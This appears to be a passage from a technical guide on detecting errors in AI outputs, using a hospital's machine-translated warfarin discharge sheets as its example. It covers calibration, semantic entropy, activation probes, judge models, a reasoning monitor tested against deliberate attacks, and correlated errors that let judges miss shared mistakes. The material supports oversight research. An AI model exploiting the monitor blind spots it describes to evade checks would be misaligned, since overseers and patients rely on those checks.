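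The second machine can also introduce an error into a correct sheet, so a mismatch shows that at least one of the two translations is wrong, but not which one. Using a different system to translate back makes it less likely that both share a mistake. The check requires one more machine translation per sheet, but most of the work is in comparing the texts. At two minutes a sheet, comparing 10,000 sheets a month would take about 333 hours.

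### Three wrong doses

The checks differ most clearly when the same kind of error gets into the sheet in different ways. In each case below, the doctor prescribed 2.5 mg of warfarin, but the patient's sheet gives a different dose.

| Check | Spanish has 25 mg, "half a 5 mg tablet" | Spanish has 5 mg, "half a 5 mg tablet" | English already had 5 mg, "one 5 mg tablet", and the Spanish copies it |
|---|---|---|---|
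| Arithmetic within the sheet | Finds it | Finds it | Misses it |
| Ceiling of 15 mg a day | Finds it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Numbers compared with the English | Finds it | Misses it if the program only looks for missing numbers and 2.5 appears elsewhere | Misses it |
| Metamorphic relation | Depends on the new dose | Finds it unless the mistake recurs in proportion | Misses it |
| Grounding in the English | Finds it | Finds it | Misses it |
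| Back-translation | Shows it to the reader | Shows it to the reader | Shows nothing |

In the last column, the translation is accurate, but a clerk or a note-writing program put the wrong dose into the English sheet. Every check that uses that sheet as its source therefore passes. The hospital can find this error by comparing the dose with the prescription in the pharmacy's records, which are closer to what the doctor decided, but it would then have to log the prescription along with the sheet. This comparison would still miss the error if the doctor prescribed the wrong dose.

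The "once" error would also get past most of the checks in the table, because the dose is correct, the arithmetic works, all the digits match and the back-translation looks perfect. A filter that flags "once" on the dosing line of any Spanish sheet would catch it, as long as it ignores "a las once", which means "at eleven o'clock". The filter takes one line of code, but somebody has to anticipate the error to write it.

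## Using the system's own uncertainty to find errors

An auditor without a rule for a particular error can still look for signs that the system nearly gave a different output. If the translation program assigned a probability of 0.40 to "once al día" and 0.35 to "una vez al día" (once a day), the sheet is worth checking, even if nobody has seen this mistake before.

How much of the system's uncertainty an auditor can see depends on their access. Some vendors return only text, while others also return the probabilities the model assigned to the words. Only whoever runs the model can read its activations, the numbers it computes internally to produce each word.

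### Top probability and calibration

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of answers and assigns each a probability. For one heart trace, it might return 0.90 for a normal rhythm, 0.07 for atrial fibrillation and 0.03 for anything else. The simplest detector flags every output whose top probability is low, say below 0.80. It needs no extra computing, but it misses errors with a high top probability, like those Kang and colleagues found in street video.

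A probability of 0.90 can be taken at face value only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its confidence agrees with its accuracy. Of all the traces with a confidence of 90%, 90% should then be correct. To measure calibration, an auditor takes outputs that an expert has already checked, sorts them into bins by confidence, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct outputs. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

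ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in bin b, and N is the total. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual ten bins of equal width, but two are enough for an example. Suppose 800 of 1,000 outputs have an average confidence of 95%, and 90% of them are correct. The other 200 average 65% confidence, and 50% of them are correct. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.07. The maximum calibration error, the gap in the worst bin, is 0.15.

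A system can have a perfect ECE and not help the auditor find errors. If the translation service gave each of its 10,000 sheets a confidence of 98%, it would be perfectly calibrated, since 9,800 of them contain no harmful error, but the 200 dangerous sheets would have the same score as the rest. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, while a coin toss or a constant 98% gives 0.5. Halving every confidence would ruin a system's calibration but leave its AUROC unchanged, because the outputs would stay in the same order.

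### Token probabilities

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time instead of choosing from a fixed list of answers. At each step, it computes a probability for every candidate token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole text. This product shrinks as the text gets longer, so auditors usually average the negative logarithms of the token probabilities instead. Perplexity, a common score, is the exponential of that average.

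Averaging over all the tokens can hide an important error. Suppose a sheet has 600 tokens, and every one has a probability of 0.95 except the dose, which has 0.40. The average negative log probability is 0.0527. If the dose also had a probability of 0.95, the average would be 0.0513, and ordinary differences between sheets would hide such a small gap. The hospital would do better to look only at the tokens in doses, drug names and negations.

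Token probabilities also mix uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about wording. A model may divide its probability among "una vez al día", "cada día" and "diariamente", which all tell the patient to take the drug daily. Each phrase then has a low probability even though the instruction is not in doubt. Wrong words can also have high probabilities. In *PARALLAX*, a comparison of 22 detection methods, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found that average token probability hardly distinguished wrong answers from sound ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 on a set of questions about common misconceptions and 0.51 on answers drawn from supplied documents.

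Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which can make the probability they assign to the final answer less trustworthy. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that work with both images and text. On a set of visual mathematics problems, reasoning raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of one model's answer probability from 0.047 to 0.200. A likely cause is that the final answer follows almost automatically from the reasoning, even when the reasoning is wrong.

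### Confidence stated in words

An auditor who can see only a model's text output can ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. This uses few extra tokens and works with any vendor, but many current models give high ratings to nearly everything. In one test in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 90 for 118 of its 123 answers, averaging about 98, but 81% of those 118 were correct. A detector that flagged every answer below 90 would have caught 4 of the 26 errors. Anthropic's Fable 5 was better calibrated.

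Calibration also depends heavily on the subject. On logic problems, *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured an ECE of 0.483 for GPT-5.4 when it stated its confidence before solving the problem, and found lower ECE on trivia. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated its confidence after solving the logic problems instead of before, its ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472 and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. On proof tasks, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports much better calibration for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, with an ECE of 0.12 or 0.13. Claude Opus 4.5 solved only 41% of the tasks, so good calibration doesn't require high accuracy.

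A newer model's confidence may be less reliable than an older model's. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, but the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than models from the previous generation. An operator who switches to a cheaper model therefore has to measure calibration again.

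Reasoning seems to make a model's stated confidence match its chance of being correct more closely on some tasks. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the correlation between the two averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. Overconfidence still grew as the tasks got harder. Developers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately. After such training in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), most of the remaining errors came with low stated confidence. A hospital that buys translations from a vendor usually can't do this training itself.

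### Agreement among repeated samples

Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so an auditor can run the same input several times and compare the results. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, rests on the assumption that a model repeats what its training supports and varies what it makes up. In the version that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested, the program generates ten more answers, and a smaller model judges whether they contradict the original answer. The operator has to allow some randomness, because a model that always picks the most likely token will usually return the same text ten times.

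*SelfCheck-Eval* includes a simpler variant that counts words. It pools the delivered answer with the samples and estimates how probable each word is, adding one to every count so that no word has a probability of zero:

p(word) = (count + 1) / (total words + number of different words)

Suppose the delivered dosing line gives 25 mg and all ten samples give 2.5 mg. The 11 lines contain 220 words, 30 of them distinct. The delivered dose has a probability of 2/250, or 0.008, while 2.5 has 11/250, or 0.044, so the program can flag the delivered dose as unusual. It would also flag a rare but correct synonym, because it counts words without regard to meaning.

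### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*, dealt with this problem by grouping the samples by meaning. Their method has four steps:

1. Generate several answers to the same question. They used ten for short answers.
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each one implies the other. A language model, or a smaller model built for this comparison, decides.
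3. Estimate the probability *p(c)* of each cluster *c*.
4. Compute the semantic entropy, H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c).

The standard version uses token probabilities in step 3. A second version needs only text, because it sets *p(c)* to the share of samples in the cluster, and it performed about as well.

Suppose the translation program produces ten versions of the warfarin line. Six give the dose as 2.5 mg, three as 25 mg and one as 5 mg. The semantic entropy is:

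H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 ≈ 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. If all ten versions give 2.5 mg, they form one cluster with a probability of 1, and H = −1 × ln 1 = 0, however much the wording varies. If ten different wordings were counted separately, the entropy would be ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, which is the maximum for ten versions.

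The score of 0.90 nats applies to the input, not to the particular sheet the patient received, so it is the same whether the hospital delivered one of the six versions with 2.5 mg or one of the three with 25 mg. Semantic entropy can therefore indicate that the machine is unreliable on this line, but the hospital still has to find out which dose is right.

The score also depends on what counts as the same meaning. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, some samples gave the year a broadcaster launched its digital service and others gave the exact date, so the program put them in different clusters and wrongly treated the answer as doubtful. On a discharge sheet, the more dangerous mistake would be to put 2.5 mg and 25 mg in the same cluster. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reports a bug in the original code that occasionally put two identical answers into different clusters.

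Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, search queries and mathematical word problems, with models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Its AUROC averaged 0.790 across 30 combinations of task and model, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed from the wording. Asking the model whether its answer was true, and using the probability of the word "True" as the score, gave 0.698, and a detector trained on the model's activations gave 0.687.

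In a test on longer texts, GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people, which were split into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the program computed the entropy over those answers and the original claim. Asking about each claim separately matters because two biographies of the same person might cover different topics, such as family and career, and that difference would look like disagreement.

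The models in that study are now obsolete. Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect only arbitrary errors, which change from one run to the next, and acknowledged that the method does not help when a model is systematically wrong. Later studies have examined this limit more closely and confirmed that semantic entropy is more useful for short answers than for long texts.

### The same wrong answer every time

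If the translation program always drops the decimal point, all ten versions of the warfarin line will contain "25 mg". They form one cluster, so the semantic entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct versions. Taking more samples or changing the threshold won't reveal the error.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how badly this affects detectors. They asked Llama, Qwen and Mistral models science and trivia questions. For each question a model got wrong, they sampled 15 more answers, and they called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the other errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones.

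Part of that collapse follows from the definition, since Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples agree, and a score that measures disagreement must be near zero for those. Detectors trained on activations from the same dataset also did worse on self-consistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 on the rest. On the science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If this holds for newer models, self-consistent errors will make up a growing share of the remaining errors. Different models often make different self-consistent errors, which is one reason to use a second model.

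Models can also be confidently wrong on questions they could otherwise answer correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that 10% to 40% of wrong answers to such questions exceeded the threshold for high certainty.

In longer texts, one error can make the next look certain. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), a single-author preprint, compared the first false claim in a run with the false claims that directly followed it. In four small Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims, which were nearly four times as numerous as the first ones. Chakrabarti attributes this to the model continuing in line with what it has already written. If a sheet calls the warfarin tablet a capsule in its first line, every sampled continuation may use "capsule" too.

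Comparing the numbers in the English and Spanish texts still catches a lost decimal point, because that check doesn't depend on the system's output varying.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether the output is wrong. The simplest kind is linear. At each token, it takes the list of activations *h* from one layer of the model, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the sum into a probability:

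p = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The weights *w* come from training on outputs labelled right or wrong. After training, the probe needs no reference answers.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that detect unsupported details while the model is still writing. They had several open models write long answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each detail and labelled it as supported or not, and the probes learned to predict these labels token by token. The training data for the two main models came to about 25,000 answers. The researchers also tried a stronger version that adds small trainable components, called LoRA adapters, to the model. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B.

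| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers, not in the training data) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (mathematical reasoning, not in the training data) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The advantage was smaller on short answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where semantic entropy reached 0.91 and the linear probe 0.92. The probes did clearly better on long text, which is closer to a discharge sheet. But the best ones found only about 70% of the invented details when they also flagged 10% of the genuine ones, and Obeso and colleagues do not consider this reliable enough for production. They also tried stopping the model whenever a probe's score got too high, but they lost about half of the correct answers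 when they reduced false ones meaningfully.

The probes are designed to detect invented details, but many errors combine real details wrongly. For example, 25 mg is a normal dose of many drugs but a dangerous dose of warfarin. The good results on mathematics suggest that the probes detect more than invented names, but they don't show that the probes would catch a wrong dose in a translation.

Probes take very little computing time. A linear probe uses activations that the model already computes. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), running the probes in batches took between 0.15 and 5.62 milliseconds per output, while the model, an old Llama 2, needed about 4.3 seconds to generate the text. If the hospital's translations also took 4.3 seconds each, generating ten extra samples for every sheet would take about 120 hours of computing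 a month.

An auditor without access to the system's activations can have a separate open model read the finished text, then probe that model's activations instead. *Grounding Probes* (2026) measured this reading step at 60 to 198 milliseconds per text on one graphics processor. At the slower speed, reading 10,000 texts would take 33 minutes.

### Access and new subject matter

| Method | Access | Extra computing | On new subject matter |
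|---|---|---|---|
| Top or token probability | Probabilities | Almost none | Needs no training, but its calibration may no longer hold |
| Confidence in words | Text | A few tokens | Calibration varies widely between subjects |
| SelfCheckGPT | Text | About ten more outputs, plus comparisons | Needs no training, but did little better than chance in *PARALLAX* |
| Semantic entropy | Text, or probabilities for the standard version | About ten more outputs, plus clustering | Needs no training, and held up well across tasks with short answers |
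| Probe | Activations, or a second model that reads the text | Milliseconds, or a fraction of a second with a second model | Can fall to chance |

Probes are the most sensitive to a change of subject because they learn from examples. Srey and colleagues trained them on seven sets of questions, using models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Llama families. With the best types of activations, 128 to 256 labelled examples were enough for useful results on similar questions. Scores fell when they tested a probe on a different dataset, and fell most when the type of task also changed. They also applied probes trained on short questions to long texts about people, films, cities and other subjects. Depending on the model and the subject, some probes still worked about as well as methods that need five samples, but others did little better than chance.

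Two other studies are more discouraging. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that none of its detectors beat random guessing on unseen datasets. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on, but one fell to about 0.28 on other kinds. A score that far below 0.5 means the probe usually rated true statements as more suspicious than false ones.

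The good medical results of Obeso and colleagues seem to contradict this, but they trained their probes on a large and varied collection of long answers. When they trained probes only on short answers, the AUROC on long ones was about 0.10 lower. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also reports high scores on every kind of statement after training on all of them together. So variety in the training data probably explains much of the difference.

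The hospital would struggle to collect such data. A nurse who spends 15 minutes on each sheet would need 64 hours to label 256 translations. With an error rate of 2%, only about five would contain a harmful error, which is far too few to train a probe. The hospital could insert wrong doses into correct sheets, but the probe might then learn to recognise the insertions instead of the machine's own errors.

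### Easy benchmarks and unreliable labels

Some researchers argue that published detection scores are much too high. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that four of six test collections put both the correct and the wrong answer into the model's prompt. On one of these collections, HaluEval, a simple program that only compared the wording of the two answers had an AUROC of 0.98 without access to the model. Their own probe scored 0.96 there, but only 0.62 when the model had to write its own answers.

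On HaluBench, where the prompt did not contain the answers, the two best kinds of probe still reached 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B, while SelfCheckGPT scored 0.54. But the comparison of wording scored 0.77 even on this collection, so some of the probes' success may come from surface features of the text. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also claim that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on a harder collection, RAGTruth. That claim is too strong, because their own results include one method at 0.78 and another at 0.39.

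The labels can also be wrong, because many studies count an answer as correct if it shares enough words with a reference, which is a crude measure for open-ended text. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) replaced these labels with a language model's verdicts, which agreed much better with human reviewers. With a Mistral model on one set of search questions, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.852 to 0.584. Semantic entropy's AUROC fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729, and its average with a Llama model hardly changed. Answer length alone often did as well as elaborate detectors.

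Farquhar and colleagues checked their correctness labels against human judgements. Obeso and colleagues also tested theirs, with less reassuring results. A human annotator agreed with the labels in 84% of 50 cases. In a test with planted errors, the labelling program found 80.6% of the errors but also marked 15.8% of the unchanged details as false.

Random mistakes in test labels would make a detector look worse than it is, since they pull its measured AUROC towards 0.5, but systematic mistakes can make it look better. If the labelling model tends to mark obscure but genuine names as invented, a probe trained on its labels may learn to flag obscure names, and those flags will count as correct under test labels from the same source. Srey and colleagues therefore advise reading their scores as agreement with the labelling method they chose.

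These studies tested answers to questions and long factual texts, not translations. Before relying on any such score, the hospital would have to test it on its own sheets, using a bilingual nurse's judgments as the labels. It should also compare the score with sheet length alone, because longer sheets have more places for an error and an expensive score that detects errors no better than length isn't worth buying.

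## Using a second model to judge outputs

If a translation program always turns 2.5 mg into 25 mg, its uncertainty won't reveal the mistake, but a second model might. The second model can score the translation, look for faults in it, or do the same task so the auditor can compare the results. Each approach works only to the extent that the second model doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

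### Quality estimation for translations

A quality estimation model scores a translation using only the source text and the translation itself. It learns from translations that people have rated. Many of these ratings come from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs yearly competitions for translation systems and for the programs that rate them.

WMT's annotators use two main schemes. In error span annotation, they mark the wrong words, label each error minor or major, and rate the whole passage from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect"). In multidimensional quality metrics (MQM), they also name the kind of error, and a formula usually deducts 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. Under that formula, a sheet whose only error is a tenfold overdose would lose 5 points and score better than a safe sheet with six clumsy phrases, which would lose 6.

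Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, describe two models that Google Translate built from Gemma 3, an open-weight language model. MetricX-25 produces scores, and its developers made it in three steps:

1. They changed Gemma 3 so that it outputs a single number instead of text.
2. They trained it on older WMT ratings, which they had converted to a common scale.
3. They trained it further on a mixture of those ratings and MQM scores, with a label in each input for the type of score.

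GemSpanEval still writes text, listing each error with its severity and category and copying some of the surrounding words. If "25 mg" appears twice on a sheet, those words show which one is wrong.

Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report the latest full results, from the 2025 competition, in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. They compared each program's judgments with human ratings at two levels. At the system level, a program has to pick the better of two translation systems overall, with about the same statistical certainty as the human ratings give. At the segment level, it has to pick the better of two translations of the same passage, or judge them equally good. The table gives scores averaged over 14 language pairs, and a score of 1 means perfect agreement.

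| Program | What it receives | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with a prompt | Source and translation | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| GEMBA-v2 (GPT-4.1 mini with a prompt) | Source and translation | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| MetricX-25-QE | Source and translation | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| YiSi-1 | Translation and reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| Sentinel-cand | Translation only | 0.572 | 0.494 |

The two columns use different measures, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless, but their rankings are easier to compare. GPT-4.1 tied for first at the system level but ranked eighteenth at the segment level, where simple programs that compare the translation with a reference did best.

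A program can compare systems accurately even if it misjudges many single passages, because random mistakes largely cancel out. If its scores are typically off by 20 points in either direction, the average over 10,000 independent sheets will typically be off by only 0.2 points. A hospital can use that average to choose between two vendors, but it can't rely on a single score to detect a wrong dose on one patient's sheet.

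Sentinel-cand, in the last row of the table, never receives the source, so it can't check whether the English had 2.5 mg or 25 mg, but it did about as well as GPT-4.1 at the segment level. A program can evidently earn much of its segment-level score by recognising awkward language. This matters for the hospital because its most dangerous errors are in fluent sentences, and Lavie and colleagues report that current programs can still miss wrong content in fluent text.

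Marking the exact errors is harder still. In an example from the competition, an Italian sentence meaning "We don't speak Italian" was translated as "I don't speak Spanish!", and a good program would mark at least "I" and "Spanish". Lavie and colleagues found that programs were much worse at this than human annotators, with large differences between languages. The organisers deliberately chose difficult passages from news, stories, speech and social media, so the programs may do better on short, formulaic medical instructions.

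The 2026 competition includes a task closer to the hospital's needs. Programs must identify passages that are free of errors and can be published without human review (WMT, 2026), with results due at the conference in late October. One entry, *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026), has GPT-5.4 score each passage without naming errors, then treats passages that score above a threshold as error-free. Another, *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), uses GPT-4.1 mini to list errors in three passes, merges the lists, and labels a passage error-free if no error remains. A score takes less computation to produce, but a list of errors shows the nurse where to look.

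For rare languages, developers may have no rated translations at all. Garland and Berger needed them for Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks. They took 2,000 passages, assumed 1,000 were correct, and damaged the other 1,000 by adding or removing random words, changing punctuation and inserting English text. They admit that this is a poor substitute for real data. A hospital could do the same for Haitian Creole, but a random word is much easier to detect than a fluent sentence with the wrong dose.

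### Judge models

A judge model is a second AI model that assesses the output of the first, usually a general language model working from a prompt. It can assess answers for which nobody has a large collection of ratings, such as advice to a patient or a summary of a consultation. The operator has to write three things:

1. The instruction gives the judge its task, for example: "Compare this Spanish discharge sheet with the English original and report every error that could change what the patient does."
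2. The criteria define what counts as an error. The hospital could reuse its own list of errors and examples.
3. The verdict format fixes what the judge returns, such as whether there is an error, its type, the faulty words copied exactly, and a one-sentence explanation.

For the warfarin sheet, a good verdict would be: "Error: altered quantity. Spanish: '25 mg'. English: '2.5 mg'." A nurse can confirm this in seconds instead of reading the whole sheet for 15 minutes. A simple program can also check that the quoted words appear on the sheet and reject the verdict if they don't. For an omission, the judge has to quote the English, because the Spanish has no faulty words to quote.

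Judge models have known biases. Many give longer answers better marks even when the extra text adds nothing, so padding may hide an error. Asking for specific faults instead of an overall mark should help, since padding doesn't remove a fault such as a wrong dose. A judge comparing two answers may also favour one because of its position. The usual remedy is to run the comparison in both orders and accept the result only if the same answer wins both times. This doubles the number of comparisons, and a person still needs to review cases where the winner changes.

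Judges also tend to prefer their own outputs. Using a different model as the judge doesn't fully solve this problem, as Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Nine judges marked answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%, so the judge had ranked them in the wrong order.

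The preference extended beyond models from the same family. Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' accuracy and found that all nine judges still gave higher scores to models whose answers, including mistakes, were more like the judge's own. The effect was generally stronger for small judges.

### Monitoring a model's reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, a judge can read each step as it appears. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor in *Beyond Content Safety*. Their program treats every blank line as the end of a step, then sends the judge the problem, all the steps so far and definitions of nine error types. The judge returns a verdict with the error type, a confidence score, the faulty words and an explanation. If the judge reports an error, the program stops the first model.

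The nine types cover three stages of reasoning:

| Stage | Error types |
|---|---|
| Reading the problem | Misinterpretation, missing constraint, wrong translation into symbols |
| Working it out | Logical fallacy, calculation error, contradiction |
| Managing the process | Endless loop, drift away from the goal, premature conclusion |

In one of the paper's examples, a problem refers to "twice the amount of rewards" and the model divides by two. The monitor quotes the faulty sentence and labels it a misinterpretation. The monitor's prompt also includes an instruction not to flag guesses or self-questioning, such as "Maybe X is true", because a model may explore a wrong idea before rejecting it.

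Annotators labelled the errors in 4,155 chains of reasoning. Of these, 1,044 contained natural mistakes in mathematics problems, and the other 3,111 came from four kinds of deliberate attack on the model. Wang and colleagues then tested the monitor on 450 chains. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, it found the first faulty step in 87%, compared with 68% for a model trained to score steps in mathematical reasoning. These figures don't measure whether the monitor named the right type of error. The paper describes the test set as 50 chains from each of six sources, which would total only 300, but its results fit 50 chains for each of the nine error types.

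Listing the error types in the prompt made a large difference for some judges. Gemini 3 Flash located 2% of the endless loops without the list and 94% with it. GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose only from 66% to 69%, and the model got worse at locating logical fallacies. The best monitor located just 42% of the missing constraints, errors in which the model ignores a condition in the problem without saying so. This is a serious weakness for medical instructions, where the condition might be "only if you have pain".

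The monitor with Gemini 3 Flash wrongly flagged two of 193 correct chains (1.04%). With a sample this small, the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 4%. An older prompt that asked a model to look for factual inconsistencies flagged 84% of the same chains.

The monitor runs alongside the first model, so it adds little delay if it keeps up. In one attack on DeepSeek-V3.2, the monitored run took 1.04 times as long as a run without an attack. In another attack, which trapped a smaller model in a loop for over 428 seconds, the monitor stopped the loop in under 4 seconds. But Wang and colleagues timed only runs under attack, in which stopping early saves time, so these figures don't show how much the monitor delays ordinary, correct reasoning. The monitor also lengthened one run from 42 to 50 seconds, because the looping model wrote no blank lines and the monitor received the whole loop as one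 step.

One attack made DeepSeek-V3.2 answer wrongly in 78% of attempts, and monitoring with GPT-4o reduced this to zero. Stopping the model prevents a wrong answer, but the user still needs a correct one. The operator also needs access to the model's full reasoning, which some vendors withhold.

### Disagreement between separately trained models

A second model can also do the first model's task independently. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) used this approach at Stanford University to monitor a commercial product that looks for brain bleeds on CT scans. The product outputs only whether it found bleeding and which images are suspicious, so the team could not examine its internal confidence.

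Fang and colleagues trained five neural networks of different designs on 18,370 labelled scans from a public collection. For each new scan, each network decides whether there is bleeding, and a program counts how many agree with the product being monitored. They tested this ensembled monitoring model on 2,919 scans whose correct diagnosis they knew.

| | Product right | Product wrong | Share wrong |
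|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks agree with the product | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one network disagrees | 848 | 454 | 35% |

The product was wrong four times as often when a network disagreed with it. If the hospital had flagged every disagreement, it would have caught 454 of the 592 errors, a sensitivity of 77%. But it would have flagged 45% of all scans, and about two-thirds of the flags would have been false alarms.

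Fang and colleagues therefore proposed giving the radiologist one of three confidence levels for each of the product's results:

| Confidence in the product | Product reports bleeding | Product reports no bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | All 5 networks agree | All 5 agree |
| Similar | 3 or 4 agree | 1 to 4 agree |
| Decreased | 0 to 2 agree | None agree |

When confidence is decreased, the radiologist would set the product's result aside and read the scan in the usual way.

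The benefit of reviewing low-confidence results depends on how common bleeding is. Among scans the product had marked as bleeding, review raised accuracy by 4.7% relative to the product alone when 30% of patients had bleeding. The gain was 38% when only 5% had it, because many more of the product's positive results were wrong. False alarms stayed below 1% in both cases. For scans marked clear, the gain was only 0.41% when 5% of patients had bleeding, with false alarms at 1.4%. These gains assume that radiologists correct every error among the flagged scans, which is optimistic for difficult cases.

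The 138 errors on which all five networks agreed with the product are the most dangerous, because the radiologist would see "increased confidence" beside a wrong result. The product had marked 117 of these scans as clear. These 117 must have been missed haemorrhages for the paper's counts to add up to its 1,315 scans with bleeding. Most of the 138 scans showed either very faint bleeding or something that looks like bleeding, such as calcification.

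A translation service could copy this design by running each sheet through a second translation program and comparing the doses, drug names and negations. The service wouldn't need to train a model, but the two vendors may have trained their programs on much of the same text.

### When both models make the same mistake

Suppose the translation program is wrong on 2% of sheets and the judge misses 20% of those errors. Then 0.4% of all sheets contain an error that passes the check, or 40 of the 200 dangerous sheets a month. Now suppose that the judge shares the program's mistake in half of the wrong cases and misses 20% of the rest. It misses 50% + 10% = 60% of the errors, so 1.2% of all sheets pass with an error, or 120 a month. In general, if *e* is the first model's error rate, *s* the share of errors that the judge makes too, and *m* the share of the remaining errors that it misses:

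share of outputs that pass with an error = *e* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*)

More judges help little if they all make the same mistakes. On the brain scans, the models' errors were far from independent, because some scans are hard for every model. The product was wrong on 592 test scans, about 20% of the total. If each of the five networks had also been wrong on 20% of scans, independently of the product and of one another, all five would have shared the product's error in 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, of those 592 cases, which is less than one scan. They actually shared it in 138. Even if each network had been wrong 40% of the time, independent errors would have produced only about six such cases.

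Language models also make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

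The 60% can't be used as *s* in the formula above, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. Suppose the judge answers each question itself and accepts any answer that matches its own. If it is wrong on half of the questions the first model gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it accepts 30% of the first model's errors.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when their makers and architectures differed. A Google model and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Part of the overall agreement may come from faulty answer keys. If the key is wrong, two good models will agree on the right answer and the test will count it as a shared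 mistake. This would affect accurate models most, but it is unlikely to explain agreement so far above chance in nearly every pair.

Goel and colleagues used a different measure and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure adjusts for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Its simplest form is:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

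If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they instead do so on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between independence and complete overlap. The full version of κ also treats two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to every option.

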